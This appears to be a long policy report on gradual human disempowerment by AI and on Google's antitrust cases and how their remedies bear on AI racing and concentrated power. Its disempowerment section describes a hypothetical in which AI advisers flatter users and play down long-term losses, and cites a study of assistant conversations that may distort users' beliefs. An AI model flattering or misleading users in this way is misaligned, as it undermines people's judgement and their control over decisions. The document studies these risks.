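The government has more money than before, but much less of it comes from workers. Consider a training scheme that costs 10 and raises all wages by a tenth. Before AI, it would bring in another 18 in wage taxes. After AI, it would bring in only 6, so a finance minister looking only at the budget would cancel it. If a quarter of the workforce stopped work for a year, the government would have lost 45 in wage taxes before AI, or 19% of its revenue. After AI, it would lose 15, or less than 5%.

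Companies gain the leverage that workers lose. If one AI company paid a third of the tax on capital income, it would contribute 90, more than all the country's workers combined. The government would then worry more about the company's threat to move abroad than about a general strike.

Economists have formalised parts of this shift. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that as capital's share of income approaches 100%, the most a government can raise from taxing labour approaches zero as a share of output, because even a 100% tax can't raise more than workers earn. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) adds that a falling labour share worsens the deficit because governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In the example, revenue falls from 24% of output to 16.5%, although the total grows.

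ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, disputes the warning about revenue. It calculated that labour's share of American income would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year for tax revenue to fall below the previous year's level, and that economic growth would make up the loss a year later. The share has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon bankrupt the American government. But the political argument doesn't require revenue to fall, since in the example workers lose influence over the state even though revenue rises by more than a third.

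*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a formal theory of why capitalism persists, models an elite that shares just enough wealth to keep everyone else from revolting. Promises the elite makes under threat are not credible once the threat has passed, unless they become institutions such as voting rights or social insurance. The paper cites research that found European governments between 1820 and 1938 extended the vote when the threat of revolution rose. Applied to AI, the model implies that the elite would have to share less if surveillance made revolt hopeless. It also implies that people should secure their rights while they still have leverage.

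### Why obedient systems are not enough

Suppose a bank has an AI system that approves loans exactly as the bank wishes. The system is faster than loan officers, so the bank dismisses them, and other banks do the same to keep up. Every bank's system is obedient, but people now have less say over who gets credit. No bank intended this, and none could have prevented it by training its own system differently. Gradual disempowerment therefore closely fits the definition of a structural risk.

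People can also lose influence when an AI system obeys someone else. A tax agency's AI would presumably serve the agency, whose interests can differ from those of taxpayers and even of the minister in charge. British officials still collect revenue in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Humans could similarly keep formal authority over institutions that AI runs while having little say in what those institutions do.

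Better alignment would still help. A person with a trustworthy AI adviser is harder to deceive, and a government can't enforce rules on systems that nobody can control. But Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough, and they concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### How it differs from concentration of power

In full gradual disempowerment, no group of people could change course, because anyone who tried to put humans back in charge would lose out to competitors who didn't. This differs from concentration of power, where a dozen executives and officials might control the most capable AI. Most people might then have no influence, but those dozen could still change course.

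Each can lead to the other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that the owners of AI could turn economic power into political power and make everyone else's interests less relevant to major decisions. For example, the company paying 90 in tax could ask for looser rules on automation, which would reduce wages further and make the state even more dependent on it. In the other direction, when a government no longer needs a large army or civil service, a small group can take it over more easily.

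A remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Breaking up a dominant AI company would spread power among more owners, but their competition could speed up the replacement of workers. A few dominant companies could agree on limits more easily, but they would remain in charge. Taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income would reduce inequality between owners and everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also give the state economic leverage over citizens, who once had leverage over the state. They call this *shifting the burden*, because people would then depend on the state to make the economy serve them.

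### Would people keep their property and votes?

The researcher Tom Davidson offers the most detailed criticism of the economic argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He notes that if wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and could have AI invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Competition doesn't obviously push anyone to let AI own property either, since people can tell an AI to make as much money as possible and keep the proceeds themselves. Davidson concludes that these forces lead to extreme inequality among humans, and that the versions of the scenario he finds convincing either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power.

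Property is less secure than this suggests. Workers who lose their savings can earn more, but people who live on investments may have no other income. If everyone lived that way, everyone would depend on the state to enforce their claims. Owning the right assets at the start may not be enough, either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful but lost ground to entrepreneurs. These replies show how property could fail to protect people, but they don't show that AI systems would end up with the wealth instead of other humans, so Davidson has the stronger argument.

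Voting is another defence, because people could elect governments that tax and regulate AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, accepts that AI will take over much of the economy, but argues that the wealth from automation has to go somewhere and that the safeguards against other kinds of disempowerment will be political. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain what existing laws mean.

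Oil states offer imperfect evidence on this point. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't need their labour. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, which is rich and spends heavily on its citizens. Saudi citizens lack political rights more than money, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a change in the government's source of income. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers.

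### Would anyone notice and resist?

Davidson also asks why powerful people would let themselves lose control. If alignment succeeded, the leaders of a few countries and companies would have truthful and very capable AI advisers to warn them. These leaders are few and deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. In notes he calls very rough, Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

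Advice only helps people who want to hear it. Davidson tried to make the best case for the opposing view by imagining about 20 leading AI companies selling systems that flatter their users and play down long-term losses. In this scenario, buyers prefer these systems and adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. The few people who want the truth use AI less and lose influence.

Some evidence supports the first step. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma worked. They looked for exchanges that might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. Among conversations that received user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had higher approval than average. People may not choose the adviser that best protects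 their independence. However, a person seeking comfort about a relationship is in a very different position from a president deciding whether to give up control of an army.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out politics. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but none that limits it, so in their account society slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". People respond to what they expect a technology to do, and fear of AI could produce mass movements, bans or open conflict long before AI could run a country. Countries might also adopt AI at very different speeds.

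This criticism identifies a real gap, because the 2025 paper covers the pressures toward automation in far more depth than the resistance they would provoke. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protests and argue that AI surveillance could predict and stop them. They also think people can still intervene. Resistance would have to succeed while governments still needed the people who were resisting.

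The history of automation partly supports the sceptics. Machines have taken over human tasks for more than two centuries without ending human influence, and labour's share of income remained fairly steady for most of the past century. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines left more complex work for people to move into. Whether AI will do the same is an open empirical question. Korinek and Lockwood, who study the case in which AI mostly leaves no such work, acknowledge that demand for some human-made goods and services may survive.

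Davidson's final argument for waiting is that this danger would develop slowly, so people could understand it better later and use more powerful AI to respond. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how that could fail if governments keep turning to visible emergencies and neglect the slow loss of human influence. The paper illustrates this with an imagined future, so it explains a mechanism without showing how likely it is. Waiting makes sense for research that better AI will soon do well, but less sense for voting rights, ownership and other protections that people can win more easily while their work still matters.

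### Proposed policies

**Broad ownership of AI income** is the best-developed proposal. Korinek and Lockwood recommend starting before wages collapse, with state investment funds, voluntary promises by companies to share exceptional profits, and *Universal Basic Capital*, which would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. As wages shrink, governments would rely on consumption taxes. If AI systems absorbed most resources without producing anything for people to consume, governments would tax AI capital directly, at about 4% a year in a simple version of their model. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes "social automation funds", and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares such measures in scenarios ranging from AI as a tool to the automation of all essential work.

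The design of the taxes is less settled. A *token tax* would charge for the small units of text that AI models process. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) recounts the objections that providers define their own tokens and could make them larger to pay less, that the price of a token has fallen about two-hundredfold a year, and that a tax on domestic providers would favour foreign ones. A token tax would also make the state depend on AI revenue, so it doesn't by itself solve the political problem in the worked example.

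A dividend gives people money but no leverage, since the payer can cut it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead proposes giving each citizen a key to a portion of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could activate the portion or lease it out, so citizens could withhold computing power much as workers can withhold labour. This addresses the loss of leverage more directly than any tax, but the paper only sketches the idea briefly, and a government able to issue the keys might also be able to cancel them.

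**Human decision rights** would reserve certain choices for people, such as court judgements or the use of force. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI ownership of assets, and making laws and official reasoning simple enough for people to follow. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more burdensome a limit is, the greater the incentive to evade it, and a country that accepts the burden may fall behind others. An official could also comply with an oversight rule while approving whatever the software recommends. Davidson opposes a general presumption against delegation, since a well-aligned AI might govern better than flawed humans. His argument is strongest when people can take the power back. So far, these proposals include little detail about which decisions to reserve or how to check that people really make them.

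**Measuring human influence** is at an early stage. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the complexity of legislation, and how much widely consumed content is created by people rather than AI. *Memetic Capture* (2026) gives a reason to watch culture closely, arguing that disempowerment begins there because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Researchers haven't agreed on what such measures should capture. Even for the narrower case of military systems, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for work on a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

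In the largest measurement so far, which covers individuals, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations. The most common severe problem they tracked was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which they found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Their definition excludes most lost skills and doesn't cover who controls a company or a state, so a society could score well even if its workers lost all their bargaining power.

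**Limits on market concentration** have the most existing law behind them, because competition authorities can already block mergers and ask courts to break up companies. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) cites past antitrust cases as a precedent for preventing a monopoly over the wealth that AGI creates. Such action could stop one company from becoming so important a taxpayer that a government is afraid to offend it. It would help the workers in the example much less, because their wages would still supply only 18% of revenue even if a hundred companies shared the profits.

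## What has Google argued about AI when governments challenged its market power?

The American government has brought two large antitrust cases against Google, over search in 2020 and advertising technology in 2023, and Google lost both. When the government asked for break-ups, Google defended itself partly with arguments about AI. It said that competition in AI was already fierce and that tough remedies would slow American AI in a race with China. It also said that sharing data would endanger privacy and discourage innovation, and that a break-up would weaken cybersecurity. Neither judge ordered a break-up, but the search ruling entitles qualifying AI companies to some of Google's search data, and Google has appealed.

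### How a search case became an AI case

The Justice Department and 11 states filed the search case in October 2020, and 38 more states and territories filed a similar one two months later. On 5 August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default, and in 2021 it paid them more than $26 billion. About half of American searches went through these defaults. As a result, rivals received fewer searches, and so less of the data a search engine needs to improve.

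AI played little part in that ruling. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta's later decision on remedies, notes that no witness at the 2023 trial had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedies hearing in spring 2025, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. Mehta wrote that the hearing had become as much about keeping Google's dominance from spreading to generative AI as about competition between search engines.

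A model's training data goes out of date, so to answer a question about today's news, a chatbot can look up pages in a search index and base its answer on them, which engineers call *grounding*. A company with a better index could therefore offer a better chatbot. OpenAI once asked Google for a grounding partnership, and Google declined, although it provides search results to Meta for the same purpose.

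### The attempt to make Google sell its AI investments

On 20 November 2024, the Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell the Chrome browser and its investments in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic, and to bar it from making new AI investments. Google replied in *DOJ’s staggering proposal would hurt consumers and America’s global technological leadership* that the plan would "chill our investment in artificial intelligence". A month later, in *Our remedies proposal in DOJ’s search distribution case*, Google objected that the case was about agreements to distribute search, and that the department could have filed a case about Google's development of AI if it had thought that was anticompetitive.

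In March 2025, the department dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), Google had argued that national security required it to keep them. The department instead asked for advance notice of Google's AI deals, and still wanted it to sell Chrome. Google's argument may have influenced the decision, but so may the change of administration in January.

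### Google's arguments

**Google has argued that competition in AI is already fierce.** Replying to the government's first outline of remedies in October 2024, Google said that "competition globally is fierce" and that nobody yet knew who would win in AI, according to Computer Weekly. In April 2025, in *DOJ’s sweeping remedies would harm America’s economy and technological leadership*, Google called the case "backwards-looking" at a time when ChatGPT and the Chinese company DeepSeek were thriving. When the hearing ended in May, it wrote in *DOJ's extreme proposals will hurt consumers and America's tech leadership* that its distribution deals weren't holding rivals back. Apple had built ChatGPT into its devices, and Motorola had added Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search service Perplexity to its phones.

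The evidence mostly supported Google's claim about chatbots. Google estimated in March 2025 that its Gemini app answered about 140 million queries a day, against 1.2 billion for ChatGPT and more than 200 million for Meta AI. OpenAI put its own share of the American market at about 85% and Gemini's at 7%. OpenAI's large share suggests that competition was not fierce, but newcomers such as DeepSeek and xAI had caught up quickly, and investors were supplying plenty of money. Sissie Hsiao, a former head of the Gemini app, testified that "no model ever demonstrates a significant lead over the others".

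The evidence about distribution was weaker. Motorola agreed to install Perplexity's app, but not on the home screen, and users could not call it up with a spoken wake word. AT&T had worried that adding Perplexity might breach its agreement with Google. A few weeks before the hearing, Google sent letters to three Android partners waiving terms that had limited their freedom to install and promote rival AI assistants. Some of the openness Google described was therefore very recent and began while a court was deciding what to do about the company.

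**Google has argued that tough remedies would slow American AI in a race with China.** Its April 2025 post described a "fiercely competitive global race with China" for technological leadership. Google said the government's plan would "hamstring" its AI development and let a government-appointed committee regulate the design of its products. When it appealed in January 2026, it made a similar claim about data sharing but did not name China.

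A plausible version of this argument is that a remedy that reduced Google's profits might also reduce its spending on research and development, which Google said was $49 billion in 2024. However, many of the companies that stood to receive Google's data were also American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. A remedy that slowed Google might speed them up, so the overall effect on the country could go either way. Google's first argument supports this possibility, because if several well-funded American companies can match its models, American leadership depends less on Google alone.

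Google had also warned in November 2024 that the plan would hand its innovations and people's searches to "unknown foreign and domestic companies". By the hearing, the government's proposal excluded any competitor that posed a risk to national security. The plan therefore would not have opened Google's data to Chinese rivals without screening, though Google could still doubt that officials would screen companies well.

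**Google argued that sharing data would harm privacy and discourage innovation.** In April 2025, it wrote that the government would force it to share "your most sensitive and private search queries" with companies that had weaker security, where criminals might exploit them. Chris Culnane, a privacy expert, testified that the plan would require Google to share more data than the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a law that sets special duties for the largest technology platforms. Google also quoted a witness from Microsoft, which stood to benefit from the data, as conceding that "privacy concerns are not made up".

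On innovation, Kevin Murphy, an economist at the University of Chicago, testified that companies with access to Google's data and intellectual property would have less reason to develop their own, and would be more likely to clone Google than to build something different. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the plan a "de facto divestiture" of search, because competitors would benefit from work that Google had paid for.

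Anonymising the data could address much of the privacy objection, but it would also make the data less useful to rivals. Murphy's prediction is harder to test. Google shared little for more than a decade and no serious rival emerged, so keeping the data private had not led competitors to innovate much. But the government's own economist, Tasneem Chipty, acknowledged that European efforts to increase competition in search had made little difference, and those efforts had recently come to include compulsory data sharing.

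**A break-up would weaken cybersecurity.** Google argued in April 2025 that separating Chrome and Android from its technical systems would create "cybersecurity and even national security risks". Heather Adkins, its head of cybersecurity, warned that cutting Chrome off from those systems would expose billions of people to attacks. Parisa Tabriz, who leads Chrome, testified that the browser would probably become "insecure and obsolete".

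This argument is about a browser, but Chrome also matters for AI. An internal Google document described Chrome as a key distribution channel for "Search and assistive technologies". Google had also built a shortcut into Chrome's address bar for asking Gemini questions, and a new owner could have offered that place to ChatGPT instead.

### What Mehta decided

On 2 September 2025, Mehta adopted all of Google's proposed remedies, with changes, and some of the government's. The table covers the requests that affected AI.

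| What the government wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No exclusive deals for Google's AI assistants | Granted |
| Search data and search results for AI companies | Granted, with less data than the government wanted |
| Sale of Google's AI investments | Withdrawn before the hearing |
| Advance notice of smaller AI deals | Refused |
| A ban on paying for default placement | Refused |
| A ban on favouring Gemini in Google's other products | Refused |
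| A right for publishers to keep their work out of Google's AI | Refused |
| Sale of Chrome | Refused |

Google had proposed to stop exclusive deals for Google Assistant and the Gemini app on Android devices. Mehta extended the rule to Apple's devices and told the parties to cover AI products that Google might launch later. Phone makers can now install ChatGPT alongside the Gemini app, and Google can't require them to install Gemini in order to get access to its app store.

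The parties disagreed much more about whether AI companies should receive search data. Google argued that chatbots were not part of the markets it had monopolised and had played no role in the government's theory of the case. Yet it was also publicly citing chatbots as evidence of how much competition it faced. These positions are compatible, since chatbots might be strong competitors in 2025 without having suffered from contracts signed years earlier. But the more chatbots compete with search, the easier it is to justify including them in a plan to restore competition.

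Mehta relied on the Microsoft antitrust case of the early 2000s. The government showed in that case that Microsoft had suppressed software, such as the Netscape browser, that threatened to make its Windows operating system less important. The remedies also covered server software, which had not been part of the original findings, because it posed a similar threat to Windows. Mehta likewise asked whether chatbots did a similar job to search engines and might weaken Google's monopoly.

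Mehta found that AI companies might compete with Google in search. One of Google's own witnesses, the Apple executive Eddy Cue, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, which he attributed to chatbots. Cue thought companies like OpenAI and Perplexity had a chance to compete for Safari's default, but existing search engines did not. Mehta therefore changed the definition of a qualified competitor to cover companies that plan to compete "in or with" the search market. Without that change, the definition might have excluded OpenAI and Anthropic.

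The opinion describes AI as a possible threat to Google's monopoly that had not ended it. People rarely used chatbots to reach a particular website or to shop. AI had even helped Google in some ways. After Google added AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the search results, its American searches rose by 1.5% to 2%.

Qualified competitors may obtain parts of Google's search index and data on how users interact with results, but no advertising data. They may also buy search results from Google while they develop their own technology. Mehta took privacy seriously, but treated it mainly as a reason to design the remedy carefully. He called techniques for anonymising user data "all-important" and required the committee overseeing the remedies to include experts in privacy and data security. The committee advises the government on which companies qualify and recommends security standards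 for them.

The security argument was more successful. Mehta accepted that Chrome depends on Google's systems for cybersecurity, storage, updates and warnings about dangerous websites. He doubted that anyone could sell it without making it much worse, and called a sale "incredibly messy and highly risky". He also noted that Google had built much of its position lawfully, through a better product and heavy investment, and that more than 80% of Chrome's users lived outside the United States, the only market the case covered. Chipty had estimated that a sale would shift just 7% of the market to rivals. Mehta did not mention China in his reasons for letting Google keep Chrome.

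The judge refused to ban Google's payments to phone makers and browser developers. He thought these companies would probably keep Google as the default anyway, because it was the best search engine, and Google would no longer have to pay them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Perplexity supported the ban, which suggests that at least one AI competitor saw the payments as an obstacle.

A ban on favouring Gemini would have treated Google differently from its competitors. Meta offers its AI through Instagram and WhatsApp, xAI through X, and Microsoft through its Edge browser and Bing search engine. Mehta wrote that he would not "hobble" Google by forbidding a practice common in the industry. He also refused to require Google to give advance notice of AI deals, because its violation had involved no acquisitions or joint ventures. That left nothing of the government's November 2024 plan to restrict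 Google's AI investments. Ordinary merger law still required companies to report large transactions, with a minimum threshold of $126.4 million in 2025.

The rapid progress of AI also affected how long the remedies would last. The government asked for up to ten years and Google for three. Mehta chose six, including a year to set up the system, because he expected new technology to change the market more than a long court order would. Google welcomed this part of his reasoning. Its vice president for regulatory affairs wrote in *Read our statement on today's decision in the case involving Google Search* (Mulholland, 2025) that the decision recognised how much AI had changed the industry, but expressed concern about users' privacy.

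### The appeals

Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing and search-results remedies in the meantime. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) wrote that those remedies would "discourage competitors from building their own products" and stifle the innovation that keeps America at the forefront of technology. Google also told the court that it might lose trade secrets before judges could rule on its appeal, according to an article carried by SpaceDaily. This was a stronger reason for a delay than the claim about American leadership, because a company cannot make information secret again once its competitors have learned it.

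Delay also benefits whichever company is ahead. Public Knowledge's *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies* argued that complex antitrust appeals take years, and that AI tools, which were posing the first real challenge to Google in years, would keep developing in the meantime. By the end of an appeal, Google might already have extended its monopoly to the market for AI tools.

The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal on 3 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). The remedies took effect the same day. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that by late May Google had not had to hand over any data because the oversight committee had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for choosing competitors.

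In its main brief, filed in May, Google asked the appeals court to overturn the entire judgment or, failing that, to exclude generative AI companies from receiving the data. Google argued that AI products "did not even exist" in the period the case covered and were succeeding "without any need to free-ride on Google's success". PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* described the 100-page brief as Google's most forceful attempt yet to undo the judgment.

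The success of AI companies is a fair reason to question whether they need help. ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing products in history without court-ordered help. But a company with a popular chatbot that writes and programs well may still be unable to build a search index as good as Google's, and may need another company's index to answer questions about recent news. Mehta had found that Google's conduct gave it an advantage in search.

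In July, the government defended the ruling and asked the appeals court to consider the ban on default payments that Mehta had refused (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). Google filed its last brief on 19 October, arguing again that it had earned its position (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*).

Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the D.C. Circuit to hear oral argument as early as 9 December 2026, so the monopoly finding and the remedies were both still under appeal at the start of that month. The parties were also disputing details in Mehta's court, where Google accused the government of seeking measures beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

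### The advertising technology case

The second case concerned software used to sell advertising space on other companies' websites. A publisher, such as a newspaper, uses an *ad server* to choose which advertisement a reader sees, and an *ad exchange* auctions the space to advertisers. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia ruled that Google had monopolised both markets and illegally tied its server to its exchange, AdX.

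The government wanted Google to sell AdX and publish the code for its final auction. Google replied that a sale would be technically complex and disruptive. In September 2025, Mulholland warned of harm to publishers and advertisers in *DOJ's remedies go significantly beyond the Court's ruling*, and pointed out that Judge Brinkema had not found Google's past acquisitions anticompetitive. Google estimated that its system handled 55 million requests a second and said it "absolutely has to keep working", according to Boston 25 News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*.

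Brinkema ruled on 2 September 2026, and the court unsealed her reasons two weeks later. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* quotes her finding that a break-up was "neither realistic nor needed". Like Mehta, she required stronger proof that illegal conduct had created the monopoly before splitting up a company. Digiday's *Why Google’s ad business escaped a breakup* reports that during the trial she had also worried that no suitable buyer existed and that the market was changing too quickly to predict. Appeals could delay a sale for years, while new rules might take effect within a year.

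Her order stops Google from making publishers use AdX with its ad server and gives competing servers access to AdX bids on equal terms. A monitor will have access to Google's documents, employees and source code. The rules apply worldwide for six years, instead of the fifteen the government wanted. According to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*, Google said it would appeal the finding that it broke the law.

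AI was much less important to Google's defence in this case. The arguments just described concerned small businesses, publishers and reliability, not China or the development of AI models. The case still matters to Google's AI business because advertising, which brought in about 73% of Alphabet's revenue in 2025, helps pay for that business.

### Publishers, Android and regulators in Europe

Publishers complain that AI Overviews use their articles to answer readers' questions, so fewer readers visit their websites. Google offers a setting, Google-Extended, that lets a site opt out of having its content used to train Google's general models or to ground the Gemini app. The setting doesn't cover AI Overviews or the tuning of the models used in search. To stay out of AI Overviews, a newspaper would have to block Google's crawler, the program that collects web pages, and might then disappear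 from Google's search results.

The government asked Mehta to let publishers choose product by product. He recognised that they were "caught between a rock and a hard place", but refused because the case concerned deals with companies that distribute search, and no publisher had testified. Google's expert, Lorin Hitt, testified that publishers were making deals with several AI companies at once. That answered a separate claim that Google was securing exclusive content, but not the complaint about AI Overviews, where publishers have little room to bargain because they depend on search. In 2026, Mehta also dismissed suits that publishers had brought.

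Google's position in search also gives it more material for AI. Public Knowledge cites figures from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, showing that Google's combined search and AI crawler can access 3.2 times as much of the web as OpenAI's and 4.8 times as much as Microsoft's.

The dispute over Android concerned AICore, Google's software for running AI models on a phone. A government expert called it a "gatekeeper" for the specialised chips that make these models fast. Sameer Samat, who runs Android at Google, testified that AICore didn't stop competing models from running on the same phone. Mehta agreed, noting that some phones already carried more than one model.

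European regulators have pursued similar complaints under broader rules. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of content from publishers and YouTube for AI. In January 2026, the Commission began proceedings under the Digital Markets Act to specify how Google must open Android functions to rival AI services and share search data with competitors. Google replied that Android was already open, that it already licensed search data, and that more rules would threaten privacy, security and innovation. The same month, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed letting publishers opt out of AI Overviews without leaving search. Google said it was exploring such a control, but that the control must not break search. This was more accommodating than its position in Washington, where it had opposed a similar choice.

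### Safety races, human influence and concentrated power

In its public posts about the search remedies, Google warned that America might lose a race but never mentioned that a race could reduce safety. It published its post about the race with China in the same month that Google DeepMind's paper warned about incautious developers. The court case was not about safety standards, so Google did not oppose a measure against racing.

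The posts also don't discuss gradual disempowerment. Google often argued that people use its products "because they want to, not because they have to". That is a reasonable reply to an accusation of monopoly, but it wouldn't resolve the worry about disempowerment, because people could lose influence through choices they made freely.

Both cases relate more closely to concentration of power. Google disputed that it had broken the law and argued that AI was making its markets more competitive, but did not discuss what might happen if a few companies controlled advanced AI. It warned instead about concentrated government power, complaining in November 2024 that the proposed oversight committee would have "enormous power over your online experience".

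Google opposed most of the measures aimed at its market power, including compulsory data sharing and the sale of Chrome and its AI investments. It accepted limits on exclusive deals for its AI assistants. Separate evidence is needed to judge whether the measures it opposed would have reduced structural risks.

This silence is weak evidence about what Google believes. An antitrust judge asks whether a remedy will restore competition, so lawyers have little reason to discuss safety races. None of the government's proposed remedies concerned AI safety either. But Google wrote its posts for the public and could go beyond the legal questions. It did so by raising China and national security, but it left out structural risks.

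## Would the antitrust measures Google opposed have reduced structural risks?

The measures Google opposed would probably have reduced its control over how people reach AI, but there is little evidence that they would have made AI development safer. A remedy that helps Google's rivals spreads power among more companies, but it may also make the race between them closer. Opposing an antitrust remedy therefore doesn't necessarily mean opposing safety. The likely effects also differ between sharing search data, selling Chrome, and selling stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic.

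### Sharing search data

In the two-developer model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. Suppose Google leads by 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and search data accounts for half of Google's lead. Before Google shares that data, its safety level is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Sharing the data cuts the lead to 0.1 and the safety level to 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises to 80%. On these assumptions, Google had a good safety reason to oppose sharing the data, though it never gave one.

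The assumption about search data is doubtful. The data that Mehta ordered Google to share would help a chatbot find current facts, but it would probably help much less with writing software or conducting research, which depend more on computing power and training methods. If search data accounted for only a twentieth of the lead, sharing it would cut the lead to 0.19 and raise the chance of disaster from 60% to 62%.

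Google may not be the leader, either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and that Argon, Google's newest, was almost certainly no match for it. If Anthropic leads by 0.2 and makes better use of the data than its rivals, its lead might grow to 0.3, and the modelled chance of disaster would fall to 40%. If every recipient gains equally, the gaps between them stay the same and only Google's relative position worsens. With several developers, sharing data could therefore make the race more or less dangerous, depending on who is ahead.

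Sharing might also keep more companies in the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that firms put a larger share of their resources into speed when the same total resources are split among more firms. However, a better search index won't make a company a frontier developer if it can't afford to train a frontier model.

The effect on concentration of power is easier to predict. Without a sharing order, Google could refuse to supply a chatbot with search results, as it once refused OpenAI. A sharing order prevents it from refusing qualified competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others would benefit most, so power would spread from one very large company to several large ones. Google's opposition to the measure therefore worked against a modest reduction in concentration, but it did not clearly make racing worse.

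### Selling Chrome

Selling Chrome would have changed how AI products reach people more than how companies develop them. Google could no longer have put Gemini in front of Chrome's users by default, but the effect on concentration would have depended on the buyer. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that OpenAI would be interested in buying Chrome. That sale would have joined the leading chatbot to the leading browser, so an independent browser company would have been a better buyer for limiting concentrated control of AI.

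Secure distribution may also make a company more patient, because a company that can reach billions of people through its own browser has less need to release a product first. Google presented a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from general release. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. But Google may have held LaMDA back to protect its reputation or its advertising business, so the episode is only weak evidence that dominance produces caution about safety.

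The government's own economist expected a sale to shift little of the search market to rivals. Google's research budget would therefore have changed little, and any effect on the race between AI developers would probably have been small.

A sale also had to be technically possible. Mihir Kshirsagar, who leads a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argued in an interview in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup* (Hendrix, 2026) that enforcers had not brought in enough engineering expertise to answer Google's claims that its systems were nearly impossible to separate. He asked why separating the advertising system should take so long if Gemini rewrites software as well as Google's marketing suggests. His question about the advertising case also applies to Chrome, but it doesn't resolve Mehta's worry that a new owner would have to maintain the browser without Google's security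 systems.

### The case that concentration is itself a structural risk

The racing model makes a dominant developer look safe because it assumes that the leader uses its lead for precautions. Scholars of competition worry more about a company so far ahead that nobody can correct it when it makes a mistake or abuses its position. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward *natural monopoly*, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training such a model costs a great deal but serving one more customer costs little, so a company's average cost per customer falls as it gains customers. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition only among less capable models.

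Vipra and Korinek recommended that antitrust authorities keep the market open to challengers and stop a monopoly over models from spreading to the products built on them. They also recommended that regulators set standards for the most capable models, including safety standards, because a company with few rivals has less to fear from dissatisfied customers. If they are right, data sharing and break-ups could limit a company's power but could not replace safety rules.

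The tendency toward natural monopoly fits the definition of a structural risk well. If the cost of training favours a single winner, restraint by Google would only let another company win. Google's exclusive contracts fit less well, since a court could end them by changing one company's conduct, as Judge Mehta did.

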